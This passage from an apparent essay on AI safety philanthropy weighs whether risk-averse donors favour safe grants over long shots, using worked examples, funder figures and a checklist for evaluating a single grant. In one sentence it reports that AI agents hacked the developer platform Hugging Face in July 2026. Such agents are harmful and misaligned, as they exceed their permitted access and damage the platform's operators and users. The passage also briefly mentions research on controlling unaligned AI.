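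Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want money from someone other than Coefficient, which is scarcer. Its extra work may do some good, but less than Coefficient's other options. Or it may be able to use more money, but Coefficient hasn't had time to check. The last reason supports Muehlhauser's claim about staff time, but the first two would apply no matter how many people Coefficient hired.

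So some groups lack money even though the largest funder has more than it can spend. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends that groups get more money than Tallinn gave them. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* notes that the Alignment Project already had a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals when OpenAI made its gift. The money could therefore go to research without waiting for new grantmakers.

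The shortage of staff can also delay the use of money that a small donor frees up. If the donor pays for part of a laboratory's budget that Coefficient would have covered, Coefficient keeps that money but may have nobody free to spend it well for a year. The delay matters if powerful AI is close, and Coefficient thinks resources received now are worth more than the same resources in two years. A donor who knows a small project well can avoid this problem by funding it if no grantmaker has had time to consider it.

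Small projects may find it harder to get funding than large laboratories. Coefficient closed one of its open calls for proposals to free staff for founding new organisations, and the Long-Term Future Fund has slowed down. But Lightcone Commons and BlueDot Impact began making grants in 2026. Neither "crowded" nor "neglected" describes AI safety as a whole.

### Whether the funders avoid long shots

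Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith why the organisation took an interest in AI about ten years ago: "It's a low probability, but a really big outcome". Berger seems to have meant the probability that AI would matter enormously, rather than the probability that a particular grant would change the result. A low probability of either would have put off a donor who needed to be sure of making a difference.

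Coefficient's recent grants fit this attitude. Its largest AI safety grant, of $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Twelve days after the first conversation, it also approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A cautious funder would have waited for results before giving new organisations so much money.

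Much of the money goes to groups that Coefficient Giving has funded before, but this is weak evidence of caution. A good record raises a group's expected value as well as its chance of success, so a funder with no aversion to risk would often choose the same groups. The best evidence of how a funder treats risk would be the proposals it turned down, along with its estimates of what they might have achieved. Coefficient Giving says it rejects many good proposals to leave room for its most important bets. That suggests it ranks grants by something closer to expected value than to certainty, though this relies on the organisation's own account.

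Berger also says that the early bets on AI have turned out well, and Smith gives the example of Redwood. When AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse the hack. But one success out of hundreds of grants can't show whether the long shots did more good on average than safer work would have.

The newer funders may be more cautious. Zaremba says the OpenAI Foundation chose areas that combine large near-term risks with immediate impact. Olson expects the new donors to make ambitious bets and to look for measurable impact. These aims conflict when the goal is to prevent a catastrophe, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen. A donor who insists on measurable results may make much the same grants as one who wants to be sure of making a difference.

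People who already fund AI safety are also a poor sample of donors. Someone with a strong wish for certainty, like Evie with her $1,000, will probably give to global health instead. If so, the main effect of this preference is to keep money out of the field, which a study of AI safety funders would not detect. Coefficient itself is giving roughly half of its $2 billion for 2026 to global health charities that GiveWell recommends (The Next Web, 2026), and describes the increase as a one-off. But a lack of staff for AI grants, or a policy of giving several moral views a share of the budget, could also explain this split.

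### How much caution could cost today

The loss from many cautious donors depends on how much of the money they control. In the earlier example, a long shot does 1.5 units of good on average and a safe grant does 1, so a third of the good is lost if everyone chooses safe grants. If Coefficient funds long shots and all the other funders in the table choose safe grants, the loss is about 15 per cent. It falls to about 3 per cent if the three largest funders all choose long shots.

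A large funder also has less reason to be cautious, even if it cares only about the difference it makes itself. Coefficient made 226 grants in 2025, according to the bulletin. If they were equal in size, had independent results, and each offered the choice in the earlier example, a square-root funder that judged them together would prefer 226 long shots (valued at about 16.8) to 226 safe grants (about 15.0). The long shots' advantage shrinks if a few very large grants make up much of the total.

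The strict test also requires donors to agree about what is good and how likely each result is, and AI safety funders often don't. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists Tallinn's priorities, which include speed limits and off-switches for AI. Most of the Schmidt Sciences AI programme, by contrast, aims to bring benefits and speed up progress. If one of these funders succeeds, the other may see it as a setback. Macroscopic pays attention to the welfare of AI systems, which other funders may give little weight. When funders like these do badly together, their disagreement may be the cause, as it was with Thomas and Lél.

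Among funders who share a view of the problem, the cost of caution depends on what makes their long shots fail.

### Projects that depend on how hard alignment is

The value of much technical research depends on the same unknown, which is how hard alignment is. If it is easy, AI companies will manage it without donors' help. If it is too hard, the research will fail whoever pays for it. Donors can make a difference only if the difficulty lies somewhere in between.

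Alignment research also differs from the earlier examples because the benefits of separate successes can't be summed. Once one project has prevented a catastrophe, a second project that would also have prevented it adds nothing.

Suppose there are 50 donors. The world is again worth 10,000 units without the catastrophe and 2,500 with it. A safe grant adds 5 units whatever happens. If alignment is hard but solvable, each long shot has an independent 5 per cent chance of finding the missing solution.

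| How hard alignment is | Chance | World with 50 safe grants | World with 50 long shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 10,250 | 10,000 |
| Hard but solvable | 20% | 2,750 | 10,000 (92% chance) or 2,500 |
| Too hard | 40% | 2,750 | 2,500 |

The first long shot has a 1 per cent chance of adding 7,500 units. Later ones are less likely to make the difference because an earlier one may already have succeeded. On the square-root scale, a long shot therefore scores at most 0.87, while a safe grant scores 2.24. So all 50 donors choose safe grants and together add 250 units, whereas 50 long shots would have added about 1,385 on average.

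This loss is large but far from certain. Together, the long shots have about an 82 per cent chance of achieving nothing, in which case the safe grants do better. Adding donors can't change that chance much, because no number of projects will help if alignment is easy or too hard.

But anyone who applied the square root to the value of the world would still prefer the long shots, by 79.2 to 72.0, because they work like the fire insurance described earlier. Only someone who gave great weight to the worst cases would prefer the safe grants, which make a small improvement even when the catastrophe happens.

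There can also be too many long shots. The fiftieth adds about 6.1 units on average, and the fifty-fourth would add slightly less than the safe grant's 5. A donor who arrived after 53 others had funded long shots would do more good by making the safe grant, for reasons unrelated to credit. The same applies to any problem that needs only one solution, such as finding a vaccine. The limit for alignment is a matter of judgement, and Coefficient evidently thinks the field is still well short of it.

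Funders can reduce their dependence on a single unknown by backing projects that rely on different assumptions. Redwood's work on controlling AI systems that may not be aligned could help even if alignment is too hard to solve in time. But neither control research nor alignment research helps if AI companies ignore it. A grant for better auditing may therefore be worth more alongside technical research than alone.

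### Timelines and elections

Some grants do well exactly when others do badly. If AI powerful enough to transform society arrives within a few years, emergency planning may be valuable, while a programme that trains students for ten years may finish too late. If such AI takes decades to arrive, the training may be worth more.

Suppose short and long timelines are equally likely. A long shot has a 2 per cent chance of doing 150 units of good if the timeline it was designed for is right, and no chance otherwise. If 10,000 donors all fund long shots designed for a short timeline, there is a 50 per cent chance that none of their grants can work. If half prepare for each timeline, 5,000 grants can work whichever timeline is right, and about 100 of them will. The chance that these long shots do less good than 10,000 safe grants is then under 0.1 per cent. With enough donors, safe grants will therefore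 almost certainly do less good than long shots split between the two timelines.

As with Mustafa's two charities, a small donor doesn't need to split a gift between short and long timelines. Coefficient already covers both to some extent. One of its teams plans for transformative AI within a few years, while the others hedge across timelines, and it thinks most of its work would be worthwhile even if timelines are long. A donor who thinks this leaves one timeline underfunded can give to that one alone.

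Elections come closer to the case of Rio and Renzo. Suppose two parties are equally likely to win, and each listens to a different AI policy group. A grant to either group does 10 units of good if its party wins and nothing if it loses. A grant to a neutral group does 4 units whichever party wins. A square-root donor scores the neutral group at 2 and a party's group at 1.58. Two such donors each fund a neutral group and do 8 units of good in total, although one grant to each party's group would have done 10 for certain.

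This meets the test for strong collective defeat, and would for any neutral grant worth between 2.5 and 5 units. In real politics, however, control of government may be divided so that neither group gets its way, or a party may win and then ignore the group. With enough such groups the loss could still be very likely, but it would no longer be certain.

Policy grants can also fail together for a reason unrelated to which party wins. When Coefficient Giving announced that Caleb Watney would lead its US policy work, it noted that good outcomes in AI, housing, energy and science are correlated because they all depend on capable institutions. If a government can't carry out complicated laws, grants to both parties' groups will fail. Donors who fund only policy groups may therefore have much less protection than they would expect from the number of groups they fund.

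### Projects with unrelated risks

The success of many small grants depends mostly on the people who receive them, such as whether a researcher has a good idea, so the grants' results are largely independent of each other. The bulletin counts 234 grants made in 2025 through Manifund, a platform where advisers with their own budgets decide independently. If each of those grants had an independent 1 per cent chance of an important success, there would be about a 90 per cent chance of at least one. For the 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025, the chance would be about 59 per cent.

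Many cautious donors would therefore reliably do less good together than they could have, as in the earlier example of independent long shots. The loss would also be hard to notice, because a small project that never starts leaves no evidence of what it might have done.

The same holds across different problems. Whether better protective equipment stops an engineered pandemic has little to do with whether an audit finds a fault in an AI model. Someone who funds both kinds of work has more separate chances of success than someone who funds several laboratories that all rely on one theory.

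But projects with unrelated risks may still rely on funders whose wealth rises and falls together. The Next Web warns that if the shares of AI companies fall, budgets for checking their products will shrink just as the need for checks grows. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly tied to OpenAI, and the Anthropic pledges depend on Anthropic's share price, so many charities could lose support at once. A fall in share prices might also mean that AI is progressing more slowly than investors expected, which would leave more time for safety work. Multi-year grants such as Epoch AI's, worth $68 million over three years, offer some protection if the funder sets the money aside in advance.

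### Projects that could do harm

In the argument so far, a long shot that fails only wastes the money spent on it. But some AI safety projects could make things worse. For example, safety research may help companies build more powerful systems sooner, and a clumsy campaign may turn a political party against AI safety.

A small chance of serious harm can reverse the case for a long shot. Suppose a long shot with a 1 per cent chance of doing 150 units of good also has a 0.5 per cent chance of doing 150 units of harm. The risk of harm lowers its expected value from 1.5 to 0.75, below the safe grant's 1, so a donor who maximises expected value will choose the safe grant. If more donors chose the long shot, the expected shortfall would grow. With 10,000 of these long shots, the total would fall short of 10,000 safe grants about nine times in ten.

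We can tell this kind of caution from a wish for credit by asking how the donor would feel if someone else funded the project. Donors who only want to be sure of their own impact should be pleased, since the world gets the benefit of the long shot while they keep their safe grant. Donors who think the project is harmful on average should be just as worried.

Having many funders also creates a risk that philosophers call the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose ten funders consider a harmful project. If each has a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly thinking it worthwhile, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will fund it. A funder who learns that nine others have rejected a project should therefore ask why before treating it as neglected.

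Other funders may have good reasons for turning a project down that they haven't published. Muehlhauser says that Coefficient has specific information that makes some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants look less promising. Another commenter on the post replied that it would be very useful to share some of that information with the fund. Knowing other funders' reasons could also keep a donor from rejecting a good project that others turned down only because they had no time to look at it.

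A commenter also calls Coefficient's past grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight" and asks for a public account of what went wrong. The commenter doesn't estimate the harm, which depends on what OpenAI would have done without the grant. The grant made little difference if another investor would have supplied the money on similar terms, but it may have done harm if it helped OpenAI grow faster, even though its purpose was to make AI safer.

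The possibility of harm also affects how fast funders should decide. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. This makes sense when the worst likely result is a wasted grant and delay has serious drawbacks. For a project that could speed up dangerous research or damage relations with a government, another opinion may well be worth the delay.

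### What happens when more donors arrive

The estimate that caution does little harm today depends on who holds the money, which could soon change. If Anthropic's co-founders gave away a tenth of their pledged wealth each year, and a tenth of that went to AI safety, they would add about $1.1 billion a year, slightly more than Coefficient expects to give in 2026. Many employees also have money to give. Olson reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation matching, and that a programme for early employees added three dollars for every dollar they gave.

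If these donors all make their own decisions, their attitudes to risk will matter much more than those of today's small donors. Suppose the co-founders' $1.1 billion were added to the total in the table and went entirely to safe grants, while everyone else funded long shots. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, the loss would be about 13 per cent. It would be close to zero if the co-founders instead gave that money to a funder that made long-shot grants for them.

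Many donors may follow the same adviser. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives, and Muehlhauser says it already advises dozens of other AI safety funders. Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says it changed its name to reflect its growing work with multiple donors. A thousand donors who follow one adviser are less likely to each choose cautiously, but they will also share the adviser's mistakes, including any about which projects are harmful.

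Other conclusions don't depend on how the money is currently divided. In any field, extra attempts at a problem add less once one of them is likely to succeed, and donors who back opposite outcomes can protect one another without each having to hedge. A project that is harmful on average stays harmful no matter how many people are willing to fund it. The same reasoning would apply to climate policy or vaccine research, but estimating the amount at stake would require looking at the funders and projects in those fields.

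## Arrangements that avoid the loss

Rio and Renzo could each split their money equally between the two long shots instead of choosing the safe grant or a single long shot. If half the money saves half as many people, Rio saves two lives through one project if the coin lands heads and two through the other if it lands tails. Saving two lives for certain is better than the safe grant's 1.5, however cautious the donor and whatever Renzo does. Both donors therefore split their money, and together they save four lives for certain.

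So the original example works only if each donor has to fund a single project in full, or can't give to both long shots. Donors do sometimes face these limits. In the election example, a donor could give half to each party's policy group and be sure of doing 5 units of good, compared with 4 from giving to the neutral group. But a donor who can't stand one of the parties may refuse to help its advisers.

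### Splitting one gift across many grants

The effect of splitting also depends on what a smaller budget does to a project. With half the money, a treatment campaign may treat half as many children, while a research project may have half the chance of a discovery, or achieve nothing because the team can't start. The table shows what happens to Rio in each case if Renzo splits too.

| What half a long shot's budget buys | Difference Rio makes by splitting | Rio's score |
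|---|---|---|
| Half as many lives saved | 2 for certain | 1.41 |
| Half the chance of success | 0 or 4 | 1.00 |
| Nothing | 4 for certain | 2.00 |
| *Safe grant, for comparison* | *1.5 for certain* | *1.22* |

Splitting doesn't help when a smaller budget lowers a project's chance of success. One project is sure to save four lives with both donors' money, but would have only an even chance without Rio's half. Rio's money therefore saves either all four lives or none, so Rio goes back to the safe grant. This problem affects donors like Evie, because a little more money for preventing extinction changes the odds of survival but not the value of survival.

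Two donors, Renzo and Rio, could each pay half the budget of two projects. If a project can achieve nothing with only half its budget, each donor's half is essential, and both are glad to split their money this way if the other does. But if Renzo funds the safe grant instead, both of Rio's halves are wasted, so they need to talk before giving.

Now take the earlier long shots, each with a 1 per cent chance of doing 150 units of good, and suppose that smaller gifts lead to proportionally smaller successes. A donor who divides one gift equally among several independent long shots gets these scores:

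| Number of long shots | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 25 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 1.21 |
| *Safe grant, for comparison* | *1.00* |

As with the group of donors earlier, long shots become the better choice once there are about 125 of them. Splitting the gift keeps the average at 1.5 units as long as the extra projects are as good as the first. But if the projects all depend on one theory that has an even chance of being wrong, a donor with enough of them does best to put about half the gift into safe grants, as the group of 10,000 did.

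Few donors can split their money this finely. Mustafa's $1,000 would give each of 125 projects $8. If the chance of success were one in a million, he would need about 1.2 million projects and could give each less than a tenth of a cent. New projects often need a minimum amount to begin. EA Funds, which runs several pooled funds, says that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot goes ahead. 125 such grants would cost about $3.1 million.

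Somebody also has to find and assess the projects. If that cost comes out of the gift, a square-root donor who spreads $1,000 over 1,000 projects does worse than with the safe grant once the cost exceeds about 30 cents per project. If the donor spreads $10 million over the same number of projects, the limit rises to about $3,000 per project.

### Pools and the last project on the list

A pooled fund can assess each project once for all its donors. This may satisfy a cautious donor, depending on how the donor counts their part in the result.

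Suppose 1,000 donors each give 1 unit to a pool, which ranks 1,000 independent long shots and funds them in order. If one donor keeps their money, the pool still funds the first 999 projects and drops the last. Each donor's gift therefore adds a 1 per cent chance of 150 units, the same as if they had funded the last project alone. If all 1,000 donors have difference-making risk aversion, each will leave the pool and make a safe grant instead.

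When the pool has less money, it could avoid the loss by giving every project a little less instead of dropping one. Or the donor could count a thousandth of everything the pool achieves as their own impact.

| Gift to the pool, and how the donor counts it | Score |
|---|---|
| Pool drops the last project; donor counts the difference made | 0.12 |
| Pool trims every project, making successes smaller; donor counts the difference made | 1.21 |
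| Pool trims every project, making successes less likely; donor counts the difference made | 0.12 |
| Donor counts an equal share of the total | 1.21 |

For most research, donors will find the pool attractive only if each gets an equal share of the credit. The Shapley value also gives them equal shares, because their gifts are alike, so it helps here although it didn't help Rio and Renzo.

Donors who count a share of the pool's good may join even when their gift would do more good as a safe grant. This happens, for example, if the pool's projects do 1.5 units of good on average but the last one does only 0.9. To know what their money adds, a donor has to look at the last project.

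### How existing pools decide

The process that distributes Jaan Tallinn's money lets a funder avoid this loss. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes how twelve evaluators, called recommenders, estimated how much good each further dollar would do for each applicant, then discussed and revised their estimates. Tallinn made similar estimates of how much to rely on each recommender, and software combined the two sets into a list of grants. Tallinn could then adjust the amounts.

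Oliver Habryka, who built the system, told Chen in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that it appeals to funders mainly because they move last and can see which grants another million dollars would add before deciding whether to give it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used the same method to estimate what a further $5 million or $15 million would support, listing only additions of at least $100,000 or a tenth of what the organisation had asked for. Because the estimated value of each further dollar falls as an organisation receives more, a large extra gift will usually top up several grants instead of paying for one new project, though a small gift may still go to a single organisation.

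The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in 2025. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) gives the previous year's total as $19.01 million. In both years the fund designed its process to favour projects that excited at least one recommender over projects that everyone found acceptable. In 2025, for example, $1.561 million of the $1.607 million recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute came from one of the three groups of recommenders. The process suits long shots because one recommender can back a project even if the other eleven are sceptical.

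Habryka nevertheless calls the fund "risk averse", meaning that its managers restrict the kinds of grants they allow, not that they want to be sure of an impact. The process is also slow. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says a round takes six to eight months, although it makes smaller "speculation grants" in the meantime, mostly within a month of approving a request.

The Long-Term Future Fund is closing. Between 2017 and 2026 it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000 each. The fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says its managers will direct about $2.8 million of what remains to existing applicants and similar projects. About $0.9 million will go to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

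EA Funds tells donors to the new fund that most of its grants will achieve little or nothing and that an occasional great success should make up for the rest. A donor who counts an equal share might accept that from a large pool, but the new fund starts with only about $1 million. If this paid for 25 grants of $40,000, and each was like the long shots above, a share of the fund would score 0.57. A share of the old fund's 820 grants would have scored about 1.2. A cautious donor might therefore wait until the new fund is larger, but the fund won't grow if all donors wait.

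### Sharing the bill

Lightcone Commons, a platform that uses a version of Tallinn's process, brings several funders together. Each funder ranks projects or chooses evaluators to rank them. When several funders want the same project, they share its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. The Long-Term Future Fund expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with Tallinn and Moskovitz among the funders. Lightcone Commons has since decided that round's grants.

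According to *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, anyone giving away at least $100,000 this year can join as a funder. Lightcone Commons adds 5 per cent to the cost of grants, of which 2 per cent goes to evaluators, and charges large funders less. This fee is small compared with the cost of assessing hundreds of projects alone. For a donor who counts a share of 1,000 long shots, the fee lowers the score only from 1.21 to 1.18.

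Splitting a project's cost removes the standoff in which Alice and Bob each wait for the other to give first, but it doesn't split the project's impact between them in the same way. Suppose three funders are giving away $1 million, $2 million and $7 million, and all want to fund a $100,000 project. They split the cost in proportion to their budgets, paying $10,000, $20,000 and $70,000. If the smallest funder stayed away, the other two would pay the missing $10,000 and have that much less for projects further down their lists. The difference the smallest funder makes is therefore $10,000 more for those lower-priority projects, even though its money went to the shared one.

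Funders can also agree on a list of projects without using a platform. If they care only about the total good done, they can divide the projects between them, so that each funder assesses and pays for only a few. This saves a lot of work. Rio and Renzo would reject that agreement, because each would be left with one project that is unlikely to succeed. They would accept an agreement in which each pays half the cost of both projects and takes half the credit.

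The same is true of 100 donors and 100 rival approaches, exactly one of which will work. A donor who pays for one approach scores 0.12, while a donor who takes a hundredth of the credit for all of them is sure of 1.5 units and scores 1.22. The donors don't have to agree about every project. If they leave out ten approaches and put the money saved into safe grants, each donor's share still scores 1.17. They are no longer certain to do better than with safe grants alone, because there is a 10 per cent chance that they left out the approach that works.

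### Conditional pledges

A conditional pledge, a promise to give if others give enough, solves the problem of the long shots that achieve nothing with half a budget. Rio promises to pay half the cost of each project if someone else pays the other half. Renzo then knows that matching the pledge will save four lives, and Rio pays nothing if Renzo declines.

In a large group, whether each donor makes a difference depends on how many people pledge. If a project needs 100 equal pledges and gets exactly 100, every donor is essential and can count the whole success as the difference they made. If it gets 101, no single donor is essential. A cautious donor who expects the project to easily reach its target therefore has little reason to join, and if many donors think this way, the project may fall short.

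The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* describes a large matching scheme already in use. An organisation chooses a matching rate between 0.25 and 4 and a deadline. At a rate of 2, a pledge of $100,000 pays $2 for every outside dollar, so the organisation has to raise $50,000 to claim it all. It can raise less and receive part of the pledge, but it must earn at least $10,000 in matching money in a quarter to receive any. In 2025, such pledges made up $9.71 million, or 28 per cent, of the fund's recommendations.

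The rate strongly affects how much an organisation has to raise. The Flourishing Future Foundation could claim its whole $270,000 by raising $90,000, while the Centre for the Governance of AI had to raise about $2.8 million to claim $696,000.

A donor can't assume that the match depends on their gift. The Survival and Flourishing Fund counts gifts toward the match that donors had already planned, and even gifts from people who have never heard of the pledge. If other donors will claim the full amount anyway, another gift brings in no matching money. If they won't, the match still displaces whatever Tallinn would have done with the money. The pledges are also not legally binding.

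Matching does little to make a long shot attractive to a cautious donor, because it increases the size of the project but not necessarily its chance of success. If a one-for-one match doubles the prize from 150 units to 300, the long shot's score rises only from 0.12 to 0.17. The match would have to add about $66 for every dollar for the long shot to score as well as an unmatched safe grant.

### Donor lotteries

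In a donor lottery, many people put money into a pot and one of them wins the right to decide where all of it goes. Each person's chance of winning is proportional to their contribution. If 100 people put in $1,000 each, everyone has a 1 per cent chance of directing $100,000. Each person still directs $1,000 on average, but only the winner has to do any research, and $100,000 is enough money to make careful research worthwhile.

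A lottery adds the very risk that a cautious donor dislikes, unless the donor trusts the other entrants. Suppose a donor would spend the pot on safe grants that do 1 unit of good per $1,000. The score from entering depends on what the other 99 people would do if they won:

| What the other entrants would fund | Difference the donor makes by entering | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good safe grants | 1 for certain | 1.00 |
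| Safe grants half as good | 0.5, or 50.5 if the donor wins | 0.77 |
| Things that do no good | 0, or 100 if the donor wins | 0.10 |

The average difference is 1 in every row. If the others would choose equally well, the donor's $1,000 does the same good whoever wins. The less the donor thinks of the others' choices, the more the entry resembles a small chance of making a large difference.

A lottery could still change what its winner funds. In a lottery with 1,000 entrants, a square-root donor who won would rather fund 1,000 long shots than 1,000 safe grants, because the pooled money is enough to spread the risk. But a donor who distrusts the other entrants would not enter. Lotteries are therefore more useful to donors who already maximise expected value and want to save on research.

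### Who can say yes

In every shared arrangement, funders have to decide how many people must approve a grant. If any funder can go ahead alone, the most optimistic one decides, which leads to the unilateralist's curse.

Requiring more evaluators to support a project reduces the danger of funding a harmful one, but it also blocks good long shots, which often look bad to most people. Suppose twelve evaluators judge independently, each with a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project and a 20 per cent chance of backing a good but unusual one.

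| Supporters required | Chance a harmful project gets funded | Chance a good one gets funded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 93% |
| 2 | 34% | 73% |
| 3 | 11% | 44% |

If harmful projects do as much damage as good ones do good, requiring a second supporter is worthwhile only when more than about 35 per cent of applications are harmful. This threshold can be much lower if the harm would be worse, as it might be for research that could help someone make a weapon.

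Real evaluators aren't independent, since they read the same arguments and often know one another. In Tallinn's process, discussion lets a sceptic try to talk an enthusiast out of a mistake, though the sceptic doesn't always succeed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio even though at least two recommenders publicly disowned the recommendation. They may have been wrong, but a donor considering the same company has reason to find out what they objected to.

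A weakness of pooling money under one set of managers is that one mistaken rule affects every applicant. Habryka says the Survival and Flourishing Fund suddenly stopped all speculation grants to advocacy groups during one round, which delayed money that about 25 organisations had been counting on. He guessed that the amount was between $3 million and $10 million. If each group had had its own funder, a change of policy at one funder would have hurt only one group.

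Pools can also become cautious for reasons unrelated to their donors. The manager who announced the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund admits considering fewer unusual grants over time because they created legal and reputational risks for the charity that housed the fund. Some of the grants this manager was most excited about were unusual ones. A commenter on the announcement adds that in such a small field, many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. So a donor who joins a pool to support long shots should check that it still funds them.

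Using several pools with different managers protects against some of these mistakes, as long as the pools don't rely on the same advisers. But each extra pool gives a harmful project another chance to get funded.

### A checklist for one grant

A donor who is considering a particular long shot can work through these questions in order:

1. *What will happen if I don't fund it?* Ask who else might pay, and what they will do with their money if you pay instead.
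2. *Does it still have the higher average?* Compare it with the safe grant after allowing for displacement, doubtful estimates and possible harm. If the safe grant does more good on average, fund that and stop here.
3. *Would I be glad if someone else funded it?* If not, you probably have doubts about the project itself. Ask the people who turned it down for their reasons.
4. *Can I spread the risk?* Look for equally good projects that could succeed if this one fails. Check whether a smaller gift would make a success smaller or only less likely, since splitting helps a cautious donor only in the first case.
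5. *Is there a good pool?* Find out what it would fund with your gift, how many separate ways its projects could fail, and whether you would be content with a share of the credit.
6. *Does the project need more than I can give?* If so, make your gift conditional on others providing the rest.
7. *How much good would I give up to be sure?* If you still prefer the safe grant, subtract its average from the long shot's. With the grants used here, the answer is half a unit out of 1.5, and the people the long shot might have helped are the ones who lose it.
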